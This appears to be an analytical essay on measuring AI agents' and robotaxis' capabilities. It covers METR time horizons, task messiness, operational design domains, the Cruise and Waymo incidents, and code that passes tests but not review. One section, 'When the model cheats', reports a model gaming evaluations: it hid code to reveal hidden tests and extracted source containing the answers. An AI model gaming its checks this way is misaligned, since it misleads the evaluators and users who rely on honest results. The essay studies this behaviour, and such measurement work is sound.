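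Errors in the human times also tend to raise the highest horizons. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many that are shorter than listed. To estimate the effect, the analyst added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent. The method is rough, and the analyst couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

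### When the model cheats

A different problem arose with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, when METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

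METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Changes in the success rate on long tasks have an especially large effect on the estimate because the suite has so few of these tasks and the fitted curve extends beyond the longest of them.

None of these treatments is obviously right. A company that wants working software will count a hidden exploit as a failure. But the model might have solved the task honestly if the exploit hadn't been available, so counting it as a failure could understate what the model can do. As in Mullins's tests of underwater vehicles, somebody has to define failure first. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats.

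METR has since used other kinds of tests. In September 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a larger update, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

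### Long and routine, short and hard

Adam Scholl argues in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) that even a perfectly measured time might be a poor guide to difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. Scholl doubts that Amundsen's achievement was in any useful sense three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand takes physical effort, factoring an enormous number takes computation, and persuading a hostile leader to end a war takes skill with people. He sees no reason to expect hours to measure all these kinds of difficulty on one scale. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus had already called the use of human time a flawed premise, although he praised the care that went into the tasks.

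METR's definition of a task deals with some of these cases by counting only coherent pieces of work that don't easily split into independent parts. By this definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and building a canal is mostly many short digging jobs.

The definition doesn't help with tasks that are short but need insight, and the timing method can make them look easy. Suppose one person in ten sees the trick to a puzzle within ten minutes and the other nine give up. Only the successful attempt counts, so the puzzle is rated as long as a ten-minute chore that everybody finishes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longer ones, where people often failed more than half the time. In a January 2026 post, one of the main authors at METR says that treating a failed three-hour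 attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours would raise the measured lengths.

The best argument for using human time is that it predicts models' results fairly well. Across tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours, it accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the models' average success. But some of this is to be expected over such a wide range, since picking a file from a list is obviously easier than a day's work on a trading program. Within a narrow range, human time is a much weaker predictor. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. After Kwa and colleagues adjusted for task length, the results of two models still had an average correlation of 0.38, so models tend to find the same tasks hard for some reasons that human time doesn't reflect.

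A change that makes a task take people longer can make it easier for a model. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of research papers. They replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and gave less information about where to look. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the file's name began with "ARA". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely and found the right file more often. This is only one task, but a team that relied on human time would have expected the success rate to fall.

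### Whose time?

The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some real repairs from METR's own software to its regular maintainers and to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer. One job, which involved adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. It was one of the easiest jobs in the set by the maintainer's time, but the models failed all of about 30 attempts. Overall, the contractors' times matched the models' results better than the maintainers' did, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

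Estimated times can mislead as much as times measured on the wrong person. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, includes estimates of how long each would take an engineer who already knew the code. Four repairs in its "under 15 minutes" group took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the easy tasks makes older models look weaker than they were and progress look faster. With these estimates, time horizons (the length of tasks models can complete) doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

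A team can partly avoid this problem by timing its own staff, since it wants to know how its software compares with them. But it then can't use METR's published horizons without converting between the two groups' times, and that conversion is imprecise because the factor could be anywhere from 5 to 18.

### The same hour in different domains

The third requirement is that the measure be comparable across domains, so a one-hour task should be about equally hard for a model whether it involves mathematics or clicking through a website. In a separate study, METR applied its method to existing tests in several fields. According to METR's January post, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images badly. A model with a two-hour horizon for software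 would therefore have a horizon of about one to three minutes for such tasks. According to the same post, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

The study also included self-driving, using Tesla's driver-assistance software. Horizons there doubled less than once a year, much more slowly than in software. But driving fits the method poorly. A two-hour drive gives the car twice as many chances to make a mistake as a one-hour drive on the same kind of road, but each minute is no harder, so the horizon mainly measures how often mistakes occur.

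METR found exponential growth in most of the other fields too, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to software. But a team can't use a model's horizon in one field as its horizon in another. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A hospital that knows a model's horizon for programming still has to find out its horizon for hospital work.

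Price is no better a yardstick than time. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, although higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours. In the January post, the writer says he still doesn't know why.

### Messiness

Scholl's other objection concerns the kind of task as well as its length. Every task in the original suite has exact instructions and a program that checks the answer. Scholl thinks such problems are usually easier than those where nobody yet knows what a solution would look like. Companies can also train models on anything a program can check, so models should be unusually good at these tasks.

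Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this gap by counting what they call *messiness*. They listed 16 features, in five groups, that real work often has and test tasks often lack.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Costly choices | A limited resource that the system can use up; a state that is hard to reset; a likely mistake that can't be undone |
| Surroundings that change or respond | Changes that happen even if the system does nothing; effects whose cause is hard to identify; an opponent that exploits weak play; coordination in real time |
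| Unclear success | Scoring that isn't fully automatic; unstated requirements for a useful result; partly hidden scoring rules; no supplied way to check an answer |
| Real or unfamiliar work | A real-life task that nobody has simplified; information the system has to find out; an unusual constraint or situation |
| Work on the system itself | Changing its own code or making itself a new tool; improving its own general performance |

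Two contractors and a researcher scored the longer tasks, giving one point for each feature present. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. It therefore adds useful information within the suite, and a team can assess most of the messiness features before running anything.

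Kwa and colleagues also divided the tasks into a tidier half and a messier half. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign of slower progress or a plateau on the messier tasks. When Scholl called the paper's checks very narrow, one of its authors replied in the comments on his essay, pointing to this check and the others. Scholl agreed that he had misremembered some of the messiness features, but still thought the checks were too narrow to show when AI would gain abilities that could transform the world.

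Scholl is right about the limits of the evidence. The tasks in the "messier" half are only a little messy, and none resembles writing a research paper or negotiating. If each additional point of messiness lowered success by 8 percentage points across the whole scale, success would be nearly 50 points lower at a score of 9 than at the average score, but nobody can check this without tasks in that range. Equal gains in percentage points also don't prove that horizons grew equally fast, since the two halves started at different levels and the logistic curve isn't straight.

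The researchers chose features for the count that they expected the models of the time to struggle with, so the count may be less closely linked to failure in later models. Messier tasks tend to be longer, and the suite has very few short, messy ones. One point can also represent very different levels of difficulty. Changing surroundings, for example, add one point, but they hurt the household planner NESYC badly and SCOPE hardly at all.

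Newer evidence from real work is mixed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that work inside OpenAI and Google is far messier than METR's tasks and that horizons there are far shorter. Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's figures. By autumn, the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

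Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours by autumn. Both are far below the 12 hours that METR found for Opus 4.6 in February, as Naam argues. But the implied doubling time of five or six months is slightly shorter than METR's long-run figure of 196 days, though longer than its figure of 89 days since 2024. The 80 per cent horizon hardly changes, because the later curve is shallower. Two points are very few to fit a curve to, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

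The type of task mattered more than these differences in length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing code to run and serve models. Most of that difference could not be predicted from how long the tasks would take a person.

### Does success halve with each extra hour?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He suggested that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

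*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is again the 50 per cent horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of eight-hour tasks. This is the formula *p*ᴸ from the Tower of Hanoi, with minutes in place of moves. If it held, one number would be enough to calculate a system's success rate at any length, and the cause of failure on long tasks would be easy to understand, since each task would be a chain of steps that all have to go right.

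The formula predicts that a system's 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. In METR's original results it was between a quarter and a sixth, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth, or a sixth after the correction for noisy task lengths. The formula also predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. OpenAI's 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours should therefore fall to about 21 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours, but the reported figure was 35 per cent. In March, the rate was 23 per cent on the shorter tasks and should have been 5 per cent on the longer ones, but it was 13 per cent.

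In both sets of data, success falls more slowly with length than Ord's formula predicts. METR also fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull survival curve, which can be written as

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1 this curve is Ord's model, and with a smaller *k* the chance of failing in any given minute falls as tasks get longer. The curve predicted the results of tasks left out of the fit about as well as METR's logistic curve did. After the correction for noise, it gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 6 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 1 hour 14 minutes at 80 per cent, which correspond to a *k* of about two-thirds.

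A falling failure rate might mean that after the first hour of a task, a model has understood it and is less likely to go wrong. The same pattern also appears if each task has its own constant failure rate and those rates vary widely. The model then fails the hardest tasks almost regardless of length and rarely fails the easiest, so its overall success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

GPT-5's repeated attempts at the same tasks support the second explanation. METR reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for the model on the old suite. If all tasks had the same failure rate per minute, a model with that horizon would succeed between 40 and 63 per cent of the time on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If it tried each task six times, it would succeed every time on at most about 7 per cent of them. METR found that GPT-5 did so on a third. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about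 which tasks the model can do, rather than whether it fails on a particular attempt.

Ord's model may still describe a single task made of many similar steps. It roughly fitted DeepSeek-R1's results on the Tower of Hanoi, where every move follows the same rule. But for a mixed set of jobs, assuming a constant rate would make a team too confident about short tasks. With a horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives 99 per cent success on tasks a person could do in ten minutes, yet Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at tasks that should have been very easy. According to METR's January post, some work isn't worth automating below 98 per cent reliability. The post estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. METR's current suite has 228 tasks in total.

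## Listing operating conditions and counting failures

A driverless taxi that completed 99 per cent of its trips safely would still crash far too often for any city to accept. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, put the rate for American drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 530,000 miles. Driving therefore requires much more reliability than METR's tasks can measure. Self-driving companies have put cars on public roads without a complexity score for streets. They list the conditions in which a car may drive, keep it within them, and count its failures.

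### The operational design domain

The list of conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself is its *operational design domain*, or ODD. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. A level 3 car drives itself within its ODD but may ask a person to take over. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, must be able to stop safely without that help. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

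ISO (2023), the international standards body, set out how to write an ODD in a standard called ISO 34503. It has three main headings: scenery (roads and junctions), environmental conditions (weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car itself). A made-up entry for a city robotaxi could look like this:

| Heading | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Paved streets in the mapped area with speed limits up to 40 mph | Freeways, unpaved roads |
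| Junctions | Traffic lights, four-way stops, small roundabouts | Railway crossings without barriers |
| Weather | Rain up to 10 mm an hour | Snow, ice, thick fog |
| Light | Daylight; night on streets with lamps | Unlit streets at night |
| Traffic | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians | Streets closed for parades |
| The car itself | Up to 40 mph, or 25 mph in rain above 5 mm an hour | Driving without a mobile connection |

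ISO asks for objective boundaries, which is why the entry gives a rainfall figure instead of "heavy rain". A company can write the list before the car drives, and each list belongs to a particular system, so an ODD meets the second and fifth requirements. But like Poole and Mackworth's profile, it doesn't show how hard each item on it is, so it can't rank two cars that may drive in different conditions.

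ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions in the place where the car will drive. It accepts that in practice an ODD "will not be exhaustive enough" to cover everything that happens there. The car therefore needs a fallback for when it leaves its ODD, usually stopping somewhere reasonably safe.

### One city at a time

A company widens an ODD by adding an area, a type of road or a type of weather. It typically maps the new streets, drives them with a person at the wheel, then without one, and then opens the service to the public. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It obtained permits for Phoenix in September 2022 and began work on Austin.

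Waymo has expanded in the same way. In June, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) added Atlanta to the company's safety analysis, which already covered Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo still has few freeway miles. Its record is therefore weak evidence about driving in a snowy city or on a freeway, and the company has no formula for converting the miles it has into the miles it would need there.

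### How many miles show that a car is safe

METR's time horizon suits driving poorly, and the industry counts failures per mile instead. Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of a failure in every mile, independently of the other miles. Its chance of completing *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

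(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *F*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a very small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so

*F* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, if a car drives *n* miles without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because a car with a higher rate would fail at least once in that distance more than 95 per cent of the time.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million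 miles without one would be enough.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with RAND's conclusion but points out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it will change. Companies change both all the time. They update the software, and they move into new cities because the old ones went well.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

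Before companies had many driverless miles, journalists often compared them by *disengagements*, when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. California required companies testing with a safety driver to report disengagements every year, and a low number per mile looked like a sign of good software.

But the number also depends on the streets and the test driver. A company can lower it by testing on quiet suburban roads, or raise it by starting work downtown, without changing the software. A cautious driver takes over in situations the car would have handled. As Kalra and Paddock note, developers can study each takeover afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed, but in the raw count, a takeover that narrowly avoids a collision counts the same as one by a nervous driver. A company could even improve its score by telling its drivers to wait longer before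 intervening. Cars with nobody at the wheel have no takeovers of this kind to count, although they may still request help from a remote worker.

### Waymo's record

Crash counts are harder to dispute. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its cars with people driving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, and weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Regardless of fault, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer that caused any reported injury. They had about 3 of the serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

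The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Any injury: people | Any injury: Waymo | Serious: people | Serious: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0 |

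A clean record in a new city can be weak evidence, as the rule of three shows. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/67.1, or 0.04 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it gives 3/8.6, or 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Atlanta's results alone therefore don't show that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers there, although the results from the other cities make it likely.

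Waymo doesn't claim to have shown a lower death rate, because it hasn't driven enough miles to test for one. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of RAND's threshold.

Waymo collects and analyses these data itself, although it publishes the crash list and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night, and it pools many versions of the software. The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a careful driver. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate on the assumption that 32 per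 cent of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

These objections don't seem large enough to reverse the result for injuries. A more important limit is that the data cover only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so they leave out cases such as a Waymo car blocking a fire engine for ten minutes.

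### Scoring the scene

Some researchers have tried to give each driving scene a complexity score. These scores usually combine the number of road users near the car, how their paths interact, and how well the car can see. A simple one could be

score = (1/*v*) · Σ *wᵢ*/*tᵢ*

where *tᵢ* is the number of seconds until road user *i* and the car could meet, *wᵢ* is a weight that is higher for a pedestrian than for a lorry, and *v* is visibility on a scale from 0 to 1. A cyclist who could cross the car's path in two seconds adds twice as much as one who could do so in four, and halving the visibility doubles the total.

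A weighted score improves on counting everything in view, because a parked car on the far side of the road adds almost nothing to it. But somebody still has to choose the weights. Researchers often check such scores against people's ratings of how complex a scene looks, or against results in a simulator, but neither check shows how often a car will fail on the road.

We don't know whether any of these scores predicts real failures, and it would be hard to find out. Three serious crashes are far too few to fit a formula to. Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would be more useful, but a researcher would also need to score a large sample of uneventful driving to learn how often a high score isn't followed by a crash. Few people outside the companies have recordings of that driving.

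Waymo's published figures do allow a rougher test, which uses the human crash rate to measure how hard an area's streets are for people. The human injury-crash rate is about 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If the same things made streets hard for Waymo's cars, the company's rate should differ by about as much, but it is only 1.2 times as high in San Francisco. Los Angeles, where people crash less than in Austin, has Waymo's highest rate. Police in some cities may record minor injuries more thoroughly than police in others, which would distort the human figures, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between 3.4 and 1.2.

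The types of crash differ too. Waymo would expect human drivers to have 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 169 in which one vehicle hit another from behind. Its own cars had 15 and 88. Most scene scores would rate a busy junction as more complex than a line of cars on a straight road, yet Waymo's cars had far more rear-end injury crashes than intersection ones. In many of the rear-end crashes, people may have driven into the back of a Waymo, which the company's software can do little to prevent.

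### A pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the street. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two documents Cruise commissioned, a law firm's report and an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

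| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal. The Cruise car is accelerating towards it. |
| −4.7 | She has crossed the Cruise car's lane and stops in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software stops tracking her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently. |
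| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her completely. |
| −0.25 | The software commands the car to steer and brake. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.8 | The car stops, then starts moving again a twentieth of a second later. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet. |

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which the company had to file with the federal safety regulator, explains the second movement. After a collision, the software either stayed put or pulled over, depending on the type of impact. It classed this one as a side impact, so it pulled over. The manoeuvre was a fallback meant to reduce risk, of the kind ISO's standard relies on when conditions fall outside the list.

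Cruise's list would have covered nearly everything about the scene, which was a city junction at night with a 25 mph limit, another car and a pedestrian. Exponent found no fault in the hardware or software, in the narrow sense of a part that broke or code that didn't run as written. The engineers had not provided for the sequence of events. Nearly five seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that they might hit each other. The scene score above has the same gap, because it includes only road users who might meet the car itself. At that moment the pedestrian had already left the car's lane, so the score would have been low. A score could include every pair of road users, but 20 road users make 190 pairs, nearly all of which are harmless.

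ISO distinguishes an ODD, which lists conditions, from a *scenario*, which adds events and how other road users behave. Companies test against libraries of scenarios, but somebody has to think of each scenario or find it in recorded driving. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical", according to the law firm's report. Koopman replies that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved when they saw the danger in the next lane. Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would not have driven on after the impact.

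Counting failures would not have revealed the problem either. This was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Fortune (2023) reported Cruise's estimate that a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, the company had about a 61 per cent chance of driving five million miles without one. Once Cruise knew what to repair, it quickly wrote a software update that would have kept the car where it was, and it recalled 950 driverless systems. By the time of the recall report, it had installed the update on its supervised test cars and planned to do the same for the driverless cars before they returned to service.

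The published accounts conflict on one point and leave others out. Cruise's recall report describes the pedestrian as landing on the ground in the car's path, whereas Koopman concludes from the investigators' evidence that she was at least partly on its bonnet first. The law firm did not review engineering safety. It worked for both General Motors and Cruise, and Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that its report omits GM's internal discussions. But these gaps mostly concern the company's conduct, and the sources agree that the car misread the impact and moved with the pedestrian underneath it.

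### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its own account of the day, the company explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they passed through more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed,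 and some cars waited in the road for a response. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose the remote workers can answer a total of 40 requests a minute. If cars send 30 requests a minute, they hardly wait. If they send 50, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The junctions are no harder in the second case, and each car's software is the same.

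An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions around one car, so it wouldn't normally include the number of other cars requesting help. ISO's headings include connectivity, but a car can have a perfect connection and still wait for a person to reply. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other and that a company that treats each car as independent may have difficulty freeing them. A scene score for a single car would not have captured the cause either, although it might have risen once the streets were full of stationary taxis.

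Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. Its first-hand account doesn't include the number of stalled cars or their waiting times, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate for the day. The company's crash statistics would include the event only if somebody had hit one of the cars.

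### What forecasters expected

Between 2015 and 2020, several company leaders put dates on driverless cars.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2016: Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer expects driverless cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years. | In 2021 people drove nearly all Lyft rides, and Lyft sold its self-driving unit. |
| August 2016: Ford plans a driverless taxi without a steering wheel, in high volume, by 2021. | Ford had none in 2021, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the software. |
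| November 2017: General Motors plans a large robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019. | Cruise began driverless rides in 2021. GM stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. |
| April 2019: Elon Musk expects more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. | Tesla had none in 2020 and began a small service in Austin in 2025. |

All four were wrong about the date, and most were even further off about the scale. By early 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. That is a real transport service, but it amounts to roughly one in every 15,000 of the about 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

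Misjudged complexity probably explains part of this. When Ford and Lyft made their forecasts, the largest published record of autonomous driving was Google's, at about 1.3 million miles over several years. An event that happens once in 10 million miles had about a 12 per cent chance of appearing in that record. The forecasters could see that cars handled ordinary traffic fairly well, but they had almost no evidence about the rare combinations that would later matter. Counting the vehicles and pedestrians on a street would not have supplied that evidence.

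Money and management also played a part, most clearly at Cruise. GM's chief executive repeated in June 2023 that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030, but Cruise lost more than $700 million in the third quarter, according to Insurance Journal (2023). After the October crash, California suspended its driverless permit, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". A better measure of street complexity would not have prevented that. Company leaders also needed to attract investors, so their public dates may have been more optimistic than their engineers' private estimates.

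The complexity of the streets also can't easily explain the whole delay, because San Francisco's streets are about as complicated now as they were in 2016. Waymo's cars can drive them today because the company improved its software and sensors, mapped the city and hired people to help remotely. To get the date right, a forecaster in 2016 would have had to predict how quickly companies could do all of that and how much evidence regulators would demand before letting the cars carry passengers.

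## How the missing measure affects forecasts

In 2016, forecasters had to get from about 1.3 million miles of test driving to the streets of whole cities. Anyone who forecasts how AI will do in an office or a laboratory makes a similar inference, usually from test scores:

1. A system gets a certain score on a test.
2. The real setting is more complex than the test by a certain amount.
3. The system will therefore succeed at a certain rate in the real setting.

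Companies and testing organisations publish many test scores, but no agreed measure shows how much more complex real settings are than the tests. Forecasters therefore judge the difference themselves, often without saying so. For example, someone who hears that a model repaired 60 per cent of the faults in a test, and concludes that it can repair 60 per cent of faults in real software, has assumed that the test is as complex as real software.

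With time horizons, this judgement becomes a single number, *g*:

*h*(real) = *h*(test) / *g*

Here *g* is how many times shorter a task has to be in the real setting for the system to succeed as often as it does in the test. If a model completes half of the 10-hour tasks in a test and *g* is 10, it should complete half of the one-hour tasks in the real job. METR's messiness count explains part of *g*, but only for fairly tidy tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence.

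### Code that passes its tests

Most tests of programming ability score a model's work with automatic checks. A software project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 jobs from two large open-source projects. The jobs had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

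An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' automatic checks 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed every check, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and one still had a fault in its core function.

These numbers are very small. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would include none that were about one time in sixteen. The result also depends on what counts as success. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing submissions, about a third of the time the jobs originally took. A company that wants finished code would score the agent at zero, but one that wants to save its programmers' time might be quite pleased with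 it.

The next study, METR (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by five AI models, mixed with 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for their strictness.

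After that adjustment, the models' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic checks, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke other code or failed to fix the original fault. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might solve many of the problems. Part of the gap may therefore come from the harness and the way people use it.

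METR also converted both sets of results into 50 per cent time horizons. The ratios in the last column are approximate values of *g*.

| Model | Horizon by automatic checks | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
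| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 7 |

The ratio varies by a factor of ten between models, although the tasks and maintainers were the same. GPT-5's ratio is highest partly because its code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'. A forecaster who worked out *g* from one model and applied it to another could be badly wrong.

The individual ratios are rough, however. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate to find the horizons. The curve requires a yes-or-no decision for each patch, so it presumably leaves out the adjustment for strictness, and this omission would make the ratios too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) adds that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, which means models may have seen its problems during training.

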